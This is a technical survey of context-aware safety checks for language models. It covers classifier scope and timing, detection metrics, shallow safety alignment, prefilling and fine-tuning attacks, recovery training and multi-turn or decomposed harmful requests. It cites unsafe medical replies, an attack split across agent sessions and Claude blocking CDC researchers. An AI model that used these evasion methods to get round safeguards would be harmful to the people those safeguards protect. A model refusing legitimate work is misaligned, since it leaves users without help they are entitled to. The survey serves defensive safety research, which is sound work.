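# Context-aware safety checks for language models: design options and evidence

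## What a safety check can read: a reply, an exchange, a conversation or many conversations

A safety check on a language model is any mechanism that judges whether a request or a reply is harmful and acts on that judgement, for instance by refusing, cutting the reply short or alerting a reviewer. Companies that run chat assistants usually use more than one check. They train the model to decline certain requests, and many also run a classifier, a separate model that scores text for harmfulness. Some checks judge only the reply, but the same words can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, so context-aware checks also consider the request, the whole conversation or other conversations.

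### How a chat model writes, and how it learns to refuse

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on turning raw language models into assistants, writes the probability of a text $x$ of $T$ tokens as a product:

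$$P_\theta(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it, and $\theta$ stands for the model's learned parameters.

A conversation also reaches the model as one sequence. Software joins all the messages so far, with markers that show where each turn begins and who wrote it, and the model continues the sequence until it produces an end marker. So a message from ten turns ago is still part of the input for every token of the newest reply, unless the conversation has exceeded the model's input limit. Whether that message changes the reply depends on training.

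After pretraining on large amounts of text, a language model tends to continue a question instead of answering it. Developers fix this with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict, token by token, the good answers in example conversations, including refusals. Preference training follows and works on whole replies, with people or another model choosing the better of two. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to those choices and then adjust the chat model so that highly scored replies become more likely. Direct preference optimization is a shorter method that learns from the pairs without a separate reward model. If raters prefer a refusal over burglary instructions, the model becomes more likely to refuse such requests.

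Earlier models worded their refusals very uniformly. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat, an early open chat model from Meta, began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The paper calls safety alignment shallow when it makes a model refuse in its opening tokens but changes little further into the reply. According to Lambert, refusals have since become less prominent as developers settled on a narrower set of harms. Some requests, though, give no sign of harm in their wording.

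### Four scopes, and one question about medicines

Suppose someone asks a chat assistant, "What is the most paracetamol I can take in a day?" The model gives the limit printed on the packet and warns them not to exceed it. This is a good answer for a person with a headache. Now suppose the same person had written, "I don't see the point in going on," a few messages earlier. The model may well give the same answer, but it may now help the person hurt themselves. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests like this, which look ordinary alone but mean something different after signs of distress.

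| Scope | What the check reads | Question asked by itself | Question asked after the message of despair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply alone | The dose advice | Accurate, harmless | The same text, so the same score |
| Exchange | The dose advice, the question and any earlier messages supplied | Harmless | The despair counts against this reply, if the earlier messages are in the input |
| Whole conversation | Every message so far, judged as one case | Harmless | The despair, the question, and everything the earlier replies gave |
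| Several conversations | The above, plus evidence from other chats or accounts | Harmless | The despair is in view even if the person wrote it yesterday in another chat |

A check that reads only the reply can work fairly well when the text is harmful whoever reads it, but it fails on advice. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected answers to health and finance questions from three leading models. Another model rated each answer twice on a seven-point safety scale, first for a generic user and then with a particular user's profile. For highly vulnerable users, the same answers fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For users with few vulnerabilities they scored 5 to 6, so a check can also use context to clear a reply. The sizes of these shifts depend on the rating prompt and the judge model, which the researchers did not validate against human raters,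 but the direction was the same for all three models in both domains.

An exchange is the model's reply together with the user's request and any earlier conversation. Sometimes the request alone is enough to show the risk in a reply. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a test prompt in which a user mentions losing a job and asks for a list of tall bridges. GPT-5 supplies the list, which would look harmless without the request. In the medicines case, the request is not enough, so the check depends heavily on what else the builder includes in the input. The input of *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), for example, consists of a short policy, the user's prompt and the response. If the prompt is only the latest message, such a check cannot distinguish the two versions of the medicines question. Exchange classifiers, which score the reply as the model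 writes it, avoid this problem only if their input includes the earlier conversation.

A conversation check may read exactly the same text as an exchange classifier. What changes is the thing it judges: the dialogue as a whole instead of the latest reply. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, set this out formally. A conversation is a sequence of turns, and after turn $t$ the detector estimates

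$$p_t = \Pr(y = 1 \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$$

where $x_1, \ldots, x_t$ are now whole turns, and $y = 1$ means that the conversation is an attempt to get round the model's safeguards. The first turn at which $p_t$ reaches a chosen level $\tau$ raises the alarm.

Judging the whole conversation matters because a safe first reply guarantees little about later ones. *TAF-MED* (2026) reports 4,000 three-turn conversations in which users asked about medicines and said they meant to treat themselves. The models gave unsafe guidance in 26.4% of first replies, 63.0% of second replies and 53.1% of third replies. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a strictly safe reply, 1,789 (61.4%) later turned unsafe. Grok 4.3 had the lowest such share, at 24.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, at 96.2%. A check that read only the first exchange would have passed most of the conversations that contained unsafe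 guidance.

The widest scope covers several conversations. If a user sends the message of despair on Monday and asks the paracetamol question in a new chat on Tuesday, a check that reads only Tuesday's chat will find just a routine question. OpenAI addresses this with "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs that it keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious concerns. Checking across conversations can also help catch deliberate evasion. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign against thirty targets in which attackers split their operation into tasks that each looked like ordinary defensive security work. Anthropic, whose coding agent the attackers were using, identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions. Stateful monitors, which keep evidence from earlier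 conversations or other accounts, are meant to do this automatically.

At any of the four scopes, a safety check cannot read what the user never wrote. Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts about the user to the prompt, but this did not fully close the gap between the two ratings. Morrin and colleagues, most of them clinicians or psychiatric researchers, write that a transcript does not reliably reveal a person's mental state, and that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say least.

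### How often a check runs is not how much it reads

The labels "token-level" and "sentence-level" usually describe when a safety check runs, rather than how much text it reads. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in its notation. A guard's schedule is the list of points in the reply at which it runs. For a reply of $T$ tokens, the schedule may be every token $(1, 2, \ldots, T)$, the end of each sentence, or only the end of the reply $(T)$. At each point, the guard reads the user's query and the whole reply so far. For a reply of 200 tokens in ten sentences, the guard would run 200 times, ten times or once, and the tenth sentence-level run would read the same text as the single run at the end.

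Alibaba's *PGuard* (2026) shows most clearly that how often a check reports a score is separate from how much text it uses. To save computing, it can report a score only once every few tokens. Two of its versions keep a running summary of the text and update it at every token, so each score still draws on all the text so far. A third version keeps no summary and classifies each position independently. It still has context because it reads the main model's internal activations, which the model computed from all the preceding text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's exchange classifier, which scores tokens in batches, each within its full conversational context.

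Conversely, a check can run at every token and read only the reply. It would miss the medicines case even if it ran 200 times.

Timing does impose one limit, because a check that runs while the model is writing can't read the tokens still to come (*FreoStream*, 2026). Three words into the paracetamol answer, no check can tell whether the model will state a dose or ask how the person is feeling.

### Where a check can sit

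The first place for a safety check is inside the model. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to take into account distress expressed earlier in the conversation, and then to refuse, de-escalate or point the user towards help. This needs no second program when the model answers, and the whole conversation is already in the input. But the same model writes the reply and makes the safety judgement, so one successful manipulation can compromise both.

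The second place for a check is beside the model. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes an open classifier, Qwen3Guard, whose streaming version receives the user's prompt at the same time as the assistant does. If the prompt passes, the assistant starts to write, and the classifier receives each token as it appears. A probe is a much smaller classifier that reads the main model's activations instead of its text. Because the main model has already done most of the computation, probes and similar methods add little more. *PGuard* adds between 0.82% and 2.26% to the total running time of a model with 122 billion parameters. But a probe needs access to the model's internals, which a company renting a model over the internet does not normally have. A classifier can also be used afterwards, and *Iris Content Guard* (2026) presents one that finds violations for teams reviewing logged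 conversations, when it is too late to prevent them.

A safety check can also read many conversations together. In the monitor that Brown and colleagues built, an ordinary classifier first scores each request, and the system then groups the request with similar ones from all accounts. When a group looks suspicious enough, a language model reads the related material together and decides whether to refuse the request.

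Where a safety check runs and how much it reads constrain each other only loosely. A separate classifier can read one reply or a whole dialogue. The model itself can respond to despair a user expressed in an earlier conversation if someone adds a note about it to the current input, as OpenAI does.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Most checks produce a score and raise a flag when it reaches a threshold. In a hypothetical example, a check with its threshold already set runs on 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful.

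| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the check flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 495 of 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 of 575, or about one in seven. Precision depends heavily on how rare harm is in the sample, and it is low here because harmless conversations are so much more common. Hu and colleagues report 95.90% precision and 92.10% recall on a test set of 14,038 conversations. Their recall might carry over to ordinary traffic, but their precision would fall if attacks there were rarer than in the test set.

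Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate but usually lowers recall too, so a fair comparison holds one of them fixed. With each model allowed to flag at most 5% of safe items, *Iris Content Guard* reports recall of 78.6% on harmful requests and 93.2% on harmful responses, compared with 66.1% and 65.7% for the next best models. A 5% limit may suit a team reading logs, but it would be too high for a check that blocks live replies. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their first exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of real chats.

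AUC, the area under the curve of recall against false-positive rate, summarises a check's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance, as *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes for its own classifiers. AUC depends on the test set as well as the check. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard both scored close to 1.0 on synthetic conversations, but on human-written ones Qwen3Guard stayed at 0.997 while Llama Guard 3 dropped to 0.695. AUC can also hide low recall at a particular threshold. *Iris Content Guard* reports that general reasoning models, prompted to act as classifiers, put nearly all their scores close to 0 or 1. Their recall fell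 sharply under the 5% limit because there were few scores in between for a threshold to separate.

Results also depend on what counts as one case. Brown and colleagues count an attack as caught if their monitor denies any one of its harmful requests, which is more generous than counting each request separately. For checks that run repeatedly, this choice can completely change how good a classifier looks. Yu and colleagues tested WildGuard, an open classifier, on their own benchmark of safe and unsafe replies. When it judged each finished reply once, it reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 95.4%. When it ran after every sentence, it flagged 45.15% of the safe replies at some point before they ended.

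## Measuring what safety training on the opening words achieves

Before adding a context-aware check to a model, developers need to know how much harm the model's own safety training already prevents. A low rate of harmful replies on a standard test isn't enough evidence, because a model can achieve it by learning little more than how to begin a refusal. Qi and colleagues showed this in 2024 on two open models of about 7 billion parameters, Meta's Llama-2 and Google's Gemma, and most later work builds on their measurements.

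### How far into a reply the training reaches

Each of the two models comes in an untrained version, which has gone through pretraining only, and a chat version with safety training. The researchers compared the versions one token position at a time using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

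Here $v$ runs over every token that could come next, $P$ is the trained model's distribution and $Q$ is the untrained model's. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose only two tokens are possible, "I" (as in "I cannot") and "Sure". If the trained model gives them probabilities of 95% and 5% and the untrained model gives them 10% and 90%, the divergence is about 2.0. If, later in the reply, one model gives two other words 52% and 48% and the other gives them 50% each, the divergence is about 0.0008.

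To compare the models partway through harmful answers, which a safety-trained model seldom writes, the researchers had a copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo with its safeguards removed answer the 330 harmful instructions in a benchmark called HEx-PHI. They then gave the versions of each model with and without safety training the same instruction and the first $k-1$ tokens of the harmful answer, and compared their predictions for token $k$. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Some way into a harmful answer, the two versions predicted much the same words.

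A second experiment made models without safety training begin their replies with a refusal and then continue freely. Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions with no forced opening, 14.4% when it began with "I apologize", and 2.1% when it began with "I apologize, but I cannot". The longer phrase reduced Gemma's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%, which is below the 2.1% that its safety-trained version scored with no forced opening. Pretraining text contains many refusals, so even a model without safety training can continue one.

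This second result shows only that a refusal phrase is enough to make a model look safe on this benchmark. The KL measurement suggests that real safety training relies on such a phrase. GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted only a 5 as harmful, so none of these percentages include milder failures.

### Why a blocked first token leaves the rest untouched

Let $x$ be a request, $h$ a harmful reply, $h_1$ its first token and $h_{>1}$ everything after that. The probability of the reply is then a product of two factors:

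$$\pi_\theta(h \mid x) = \pi_\theta(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi_\theta(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can make the product tiny by shrinking the first factor alone. The numbers below are invented, and they lump all harmful replies together.

| Model | Chance of a compliant opening | Chance of harm after that opening | Chance of a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Trained on the opening only | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.0005 |
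| Trained further into the reply | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.00003 |

On 330 harmful instructions, the untrained model would give about 99 harmful replies. The other two models would average 0.17 and 0.01, so a test of this size would probably find no harmful replies from either. They differ only when, for whatever reason, the opening words of a reply don't refuse. The first model then goes on to give a harmful reply half the time, and the second 3% of the time.

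The real Llama-2-7B-Chat was close to the middle row. After five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases, and after forty tokens in 57.0%. Attacks can also succeed without supplying the model's opening words. One that only varied the settings for how randomly each token is chosen succeeded on 54.9% of the instructions.

### Why ordinary training rewards the shortcut

In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates refusals that people have written. People don't normally write half a set of burglary instructions and then decline to continue, so the examples never show the model how to stop partway through a harmful reply. Reinforcement learning scores replies that the model itself writes. Once nearly all of its replies to harmful requests open with a refusal, there are few replies with a harmful opening to score, so training rarely penalises what follows one. Gu,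 Wang and colleagues (2025) add in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* that preference training usually penalises drifting away from the original model, which favours changing just a few tokens.

Each fine-tuning step also tends to change the first words of a refusal more than the later ones. Fine-tuning reduces the loss $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct next token, and the push on that token's score is proportional to $1-p$. If the model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 2% before safety training, $1-p$ is 0.98. Six words into the refusal, the next word may already have a probability of 95%, so $1-p$ is only 0.05.

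In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) call a model's tendency to continue whatever it has begun "autoregressive consistency". They prove that it makes the training signal small at late positions, both in supervised fine-tuning and in direct preference optimization. The proof assumes that later tokens become almost certain. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, they report that token probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens, but only to around 0.5, where the training signal is still half its maximum. The theory therefore explains well why later tokens contribute less to training than the first ones, but it is less convincing on why they would contribute almost nothing.

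### Training a model to turn back

The first remedy that Qi and colleagues tried was to supply the missing examples. A safety recovery example consists of a harmful request $x$, a harmful reply $h$ and a refusal $r$. The model reads the request and the first $k$ tokens of the harmful reply, and learns to continue with the refusal. The resulting text is odd, since it breaks off in the middle of an instruction to say "I cannot fulfill your request", but that oddness is why ordinary training data lacks it. The full objective is

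$$\min_\theta \; \alpha \, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

where $x'$ is a harmless request and $y'$ the answer that the model gave before this extra training. The second term is there to stop the model from becoming less useful. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and used 256 recovery examples. Half the time $k$ was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random depth from 1 to 100 tokens. Meta had not published its training pipeline, so they applied all this to the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat instead of training a model from the start.

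| Test (share of harmful replies) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| After 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| After 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| After 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| After 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Machine-optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |

Retraining made the model's answers only slightly worse. In a standard comparison against an older OpenAI model, they won 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before. The divergence from the untrained model also rose at later positions, as intended. But the deepest test stopped at 40 tokens, well within the range covered in training, so these figures don't show whether the model had learned to recognise harm at any depth or only at the depths it was trained on. Retraining also protected much less against optimised requests, only halving the share of harmful answers.

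### Protecting the opening during later training

Companies often let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and this can strip out safety training very quickly. With 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat went from 1.5% harmful replies to 22.4% after two updates and 87.9% after six. The first few tokens changed most. If the safety training sits mainly in those tokens, holding them still during fine-tuning should preserve it, and the second remedy does this with a different loss:

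$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_{t} \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the model before the customer's fine-tuning. The constant $\beta_t$ sets how tightly position $t$ must stay near that model. Its effect is easiest to see in the gradient, which is the ordinary one multiplied by a weight:

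$$w_t = 2\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

When fine-tuning starts, the two models are identical, so every weight is 1. Suppose fine-tuning then makes a token ten times as likely as before. Qi and colleagues set $\beta$ to 2 for the second to fifth tokens, which gives a weight of about 0.02 and almost stops learning there. From the sixth token on, they set $\beta$ to 0.1, which gives a weight of 0.89, so learning continues nearly as usual. For the first token, they set $\beta$ to 0.5, which gives a weight between these two.

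After fine-tuning on the harmful examples, Llama gave 4.6% harmful replies with the constrained loss and 88.9% with the ordinary one. For Gemma, the figures were 1.9% and 81.6%. The constrained loss also helped customers who meant no harm. Fine-tuning Llama to summarise dialogues raised its harmful replies from 1.5% to 23.4% with the ordinary loss, but only to 3.2% with the constrained one, with little reduction in summary quality. On school mathematics problems, Llama got 37.4% correct with the constrained loss, compared with 41.7% with the ordinary one, while Gemma's accuracy did not fall.

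This remedy works only where the company runs the fine-tuning itself, because anyone who can download the weights can use the ordinary loss instead. Training on recovery examples does not replace it, since harmful fine-tuning still made the retrained Llama less safe, though the damage was smaller in several cases.

### Using a single token as a defence

Some defences exploit shallow alignment instead of repairing it. Gu and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 harmful queries and found that every refusal began with the token "I", followed in 96% of cases by "cannot fulfill". Their method collects refusals from a model, confirms them with GPT-4 and counts how often each first token occurs. It then draws the first token of every reply from those counts, and the model writes the rest normally.

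A model forced to begin with "I" can still help, because "I can help with that" begins the same way. The researchers therefore limited the method to one token, after finding that longer forced openings made ordinary answers worse. On four open models and eight kinds of attack, they report substantially less harmful output, with little loss of usefulness and almost no delay.

The method itself ignores context. It applies the same first token to a request for a recipe and a request for a weapon, and relies entirely on the model to tell them apart at the second token. It also needs a model whose refusals all start in much the same way.

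### Does the finding hold for newer models?

For open models, the evidence mostly shows that safety training changes the opening words more than later ones. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the KL measurement on Llama 3.1 8B and found a divergence of about 1.8 at early positions and 0.5 at late ones. They also found that the tokens the untrained model still preferred were mainly punctuation, formatting and common words. KL divergence counts any change in wording, including changes of style unrelated to safety, so a high value late in the reply doesn't prove that the model will refuse there.

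Behavioural tests avoid that problem. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) used a deliberately misaligned model to write long harmful answers, had other models continue them from various points, and checked for a refusal in the next 50 tokens. On one benchmark of plainly harmful requests, refusal rates for several models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, fell from nearly 100% to below 10% after 25 tokens of a harmful answer. Claude Sonnet 4's rate fell more slowly, to below 25% at 100 tokens.

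The same study tested whether the training still works beyond the 40 tokens used in the earlier tests. At 500 tokens, ordinary Gemma-2-9B refused between 0% and 1.3% of the time across four benchmarks, while a version trained on recovery examples refused between 47% and 61% of the time. So the training carries over to greater depths, but its effect weakens considerably. The researchers detected refusals by keywords, so a harmless change of subject would count as a failure, and their percentages are not directly comparable with the harmfulness scores from 2024.

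*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey, covering 32 open models with between 3 billion and 235 billion parameters. Inserting a compliant sentence at the start of the reply raised the share of harmful replies by an average of 41.4 percentage points in models that answered directly, to 3.4 times its usual level. Putting the same sentence at the end of the user's message raised it by only 5 points. This is strong evidence that the models have learned to assess users' messages much better than their own replies. Larger models were not consistently safer.

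Some commercial models did far better. On one benchmark, GPT-5.2 gave harmful replies to 0.19% of requests with or without the imposed opening, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 1.9% without the opening to 3.5% with it. The Claude result is more informative because its interface let a developer write the start of the reply. For GPT-5.2, the researchers adapted the same message format, and the model may have treated the opening as an earlier message instead of as its own unfinished reply. The imposed opening was also short, so the test does not show how either model would behave after hundreds of harmful tokens. Both were leading models at the end of 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones.

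Lyu and colleagues dispute the explanation for these results more than the results themselves. In their experiments, a model could be steered into harmful output even after a long stretch of refusal, so a refusal that continues deep into the reply is not necessarily secure. They argue that training should teach a model to stop producing harmful content wherever in the reply it begins. Recovery examples teach this only for replies that are harmful from the first token.

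### Reasoning models: an early decision in a different place

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, so they can consider a request before the first word of the reply. If they did so, the shallow pattern might disappear. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested this on four open models, among them Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a simple probe on each model's internal activations at the first token of thinking to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. The probes' AUCs ranged from 0.84 to 0.95. The first word itself predicted almost nothing, so the information was in the activations, before any visible reasoning.

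The thinking that followed seldom changed the outcome. When the researchers cut the thinking off after its first fifth and sampled eight final answers from that point, the answers nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. Switching thinking on or off left the usual decision unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts. Where the decision did change, no model became both less likely to help with harmful requests and less likely to refuse acceptable ones (over-refusal).

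An earlier study, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025), gives thinking a larger role. It had four models think about each prompt five times and sampled five answers from each piece of thinking. Answers that shared the same thinking agreed much more than answers that shared only the prompt, so the decision could not always have been final before the thinking began. On the prompts where thinking mattered most, the decision formed gradually in GPT-OSS-20B, while in a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often settled it. For one prompt, the small model refused every time if it began by noting that someone was asking it the question, and almost always complied if it began as though it were working out the answer for itself.

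The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Yamaguchi and colleagues selected prompts on which the models wavered, while Ri and colleagues averaged over thousands of prompts, most of which did not make the models waver. When the distilled model decides in the first sentence of its thinking, it is still deciding in its opening words, although the user doesn't see them.

A third pattern appears in reasoning models with poor safety records. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, used a probe to track signs of a coming refusal during the model's thinking. The probe's refusal score stayed high for most of the thinking, then dropped abruptly over the last few tokens before the answer. Well-aligned models showed little or no drop. On this account, the less safe models recognise the harm but fail to act on it. However, the probe was trained on harmful requests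 as examples of refusal and ordinary chats as examples of compliance, so it may partly have been detecting a harmful topic rather than an intention to refuse.

Li and colleagues found that models recovered more often from an imposed opening when they could think first. The opening increased harmful replies by 34.6 points with thinking and by 41.4 points without it. When no opening was imposed, the thinking mode tended to be less safe, partly because the researchers also counted harmful material in the thinking itself. This is consistent with Ri and colleagues' doubts about ordinary requests.

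Training can change where in a response the model decides whether to comply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment before it decides, an approach related to the Assess, Decide, Respond method. The model's divergence from a version without the safety training is spread over the assessment and peaks near the decision. It is less certain that such training makes models better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Ri and colleagues tested six training methods and found that they mostly reduced either compliance with harmful prompts or refusal of harmless ones while increasing the other. One method cut Qwen3-8B's compliance with a set of hard harmful prompts from 86.9% to 30.9%, but raised its refusals of harmless ones from 6.0% to 44.6%. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) test a method that was not among those six. They reward the model separately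 for safe reasoning, a harmless reply, agreement between the two and useful advice, and they report better safety with less over-refusal on models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters.

### Taking the baseline for a new check

Because models now differ so much, a builder has to test the specific model that the check will protect. The first tests use the usual harmful requests. The next use the same requests with part of the reply already written, at several lengths, including some longer than any covered in the safety training. Harmless requests are also necessary, because a model that refuses everything would pass the other tests.

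Zhang and colleagues compared separate classifiers with Gemma trained on recovery examples. On the 500-token test, Gemma refused 47% to 61% of the time. Llama Guard 4, given the request and the partial reply, flagged 91% to 95% of cases, and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3 flagged 96% to nearly 100%. Much of the gap is probably because a classifier doesn't have to continue the reply. But Llama Guard 4 also wrongly flagged 13.2% of a set of general knowledge questions, while the retrained Gemma refused 0.3% of them.

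All these tests begin with a request already labelled harmful, and nearly all consist of a single message. Recovery examples likewise require someone to judge a request harmful and pair it with a refusal, which nobody would do for a question about the daily limit for paracetamol. Even a model with perfectly deep alignment would therefore answer that question in full, whatever the user had written a few messages earlier, unless its training had also taught it to connect the question to those messages. Deep alignment within one reply would not have guaranteed safety in the medicine conversations of *TAF-MED* either, since many of them began with a safe reply and turned unsafe in a later one.

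## Finding out which harms appear only in context

The first design decision is which harms the check must catch. If each harm is recognizable from a single message, the model's own refusals and a classifier that reads one message at a time may be enough. Checking context is worthwhile only for harms that a reader of one message would miss. Such harms clearly exist, but the best-known evidence for them, that models fail more often in long conversations, is easy to misread.

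### Four harms and one false alarm

The simplest case is a reply that looks harmless until you read the request. "Yes, half an hour should be plenty" is dangerous advice if the user has just drunk four glasses of wine and asked whether half an hour is long enough to wait before driving home. To catch this, a check needs only the request and the reply.

A request can also escalate over several turns. A user asks for a comic poem about a bossy manager, has the model add her real name and then her habits, requests a nastier version, and finally asks for one to send her anonymously every morning. Each message asks for slightly more than the last, and it is almost impossible to recognize the harm from "make it a bit nastier" alone.

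A decomposed request is a harmful task divided into parts that each look harmless. A student whose exam rules forbid outside help could ask for a reading list, then some possible arguments, then a sample opening, and join the answers together. No message is worse than the one before it, so a check that only detects conversations getting worse will miss the request. If the student asks each question in a new chat, even a check on whole conversations will miss it.

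Distress can show gradually too. A user might mention sleeping badly one evening, skipping meals the next, and later that they have stopped answering friends' calls, then ask for a polite note cancelling all their plans for the month. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, cite a real case in which ordinary advice reached people it could harm. The US National Eating Disorders Association withdrew its chatbot, Tessa, after users reported that it repeatedly recommended weight loss, calorie restriction and frequent weighing. Users in such cases aren't trying to get round a safeguard, so a check trained only on attacks may look for the wrong signs.

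Context can also make a suspicious request acceptable. "How do I open a locked car without the key?" sounds less suspicious if the user has just written that a toddler is inside with the keys. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example involving a reply, in which a model repeats attack methods from a document to explain how to defend against them, and a judge that has not understood the document marks the reply unsafe. Such mistakes can hinder legitimate work. Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak, according to *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026).

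Anyone can type that they work for a disease control agency, and an attacker would invent this kind of context to get a request approved. A builder might therefore let a verified account or a document in the conversation clear a request, but give much less weight to a bare claim about who is asking. Context that counts against a request is usually safe to believe, since few people invent reasons for a model to refuse them.

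### How context changes human judgements

All five cases depend on the assumption that people would judge the same words differently in a different setting. *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on requests that safety benchmarks normally present alone. It uses the idea of contextual integrity, from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's work on privacy. She argues that whether it is right to pass on information depends on the norms of the setting, including who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns and on what terms. For example, a patient may properly share a diagnosis with a doctor, but the doctor should not pass it on to the patient's employer.

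*CASE-Bench* attaches formally described settings to each request and asks people whether a model should answer. It used a power analysis to choose enough raters to detect a real difference, instead of relying on a majority vote among a few. Context changed the judgements substantially, and the effect was statistically significant (p < 0.0001). Models often disagreed with the raters, and commercial models did so particularly in the safe settings, where people thought an answer was fine.

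Context can also make an answer look worse, as in the user-welfare study by Kempermann and colleagues, but a model did the rating there, so *CASE-Bench* is better evidence about what people think. Given both results, whoever labels the examples in a test set has to see the context, even if the check will not. Otherwise the labels will contain the same errors as the check, and the check will score well despite them.

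### What gets through when each piece looks harmless

Picture stories show most clearly how a harm can appear only in context. A Nazi picture book from 1936 shows a prosperous couple consulting a thin Jewish lawyer, then shows the couple poor and the lawyer fat and rich. Each picture is ordinary on its own, and the antisemitic claim comes from the change between them. In *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested whether image generators would draw new stories of this kind, one panel per turn.

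Researchers adapted 55 hateful narratives from an online message board into sequences of two to five prompts, each describing an ordinary scene. They made versions of each sequence in two languages and three drawing styles, 330 in all, and ran every version three times on each of five models. The models completed 4,717 of the 4,950 sets of images. Human annotators found that every model conveyed the intended hateful story in more than 80% of its completed sets, and GPT Image 2 did so in 99.0%. Newer models tended to do this more often than their predecessors, probably because they are better at keeping characters consistent and following instructions.

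Existing detectors did badly on these images. Of the dedicated safety models, the best caught 34.9% of the hateful sets, while Llama Guard 4 caught 1.4% and LlavaGuard none. A general model that reads both images and text caught 67.5%. The detectors received several images together where the software allowed it, so seeing the images together was not enough, and a detector also has to take into account how they relate. A monitor that read all the prompts so far caught 97.3% of the stories and wrongly flagged 1.82% of the harmless ones.

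That false-positive rate is more informative than most because the harmless stories were minimally edited copies of the hateful ones, so a monitor could not pass by reacting to the topic. But the researchers designed every story so that its panels would look innocent, so the results measure how badly detectors handle such stories, not how often users ask for them. The monitor also had an easier job than the image detectors in one respect, since it read the written prompts and did not have to interpret pictures.

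### Why more failures need not mean weaker safeguards

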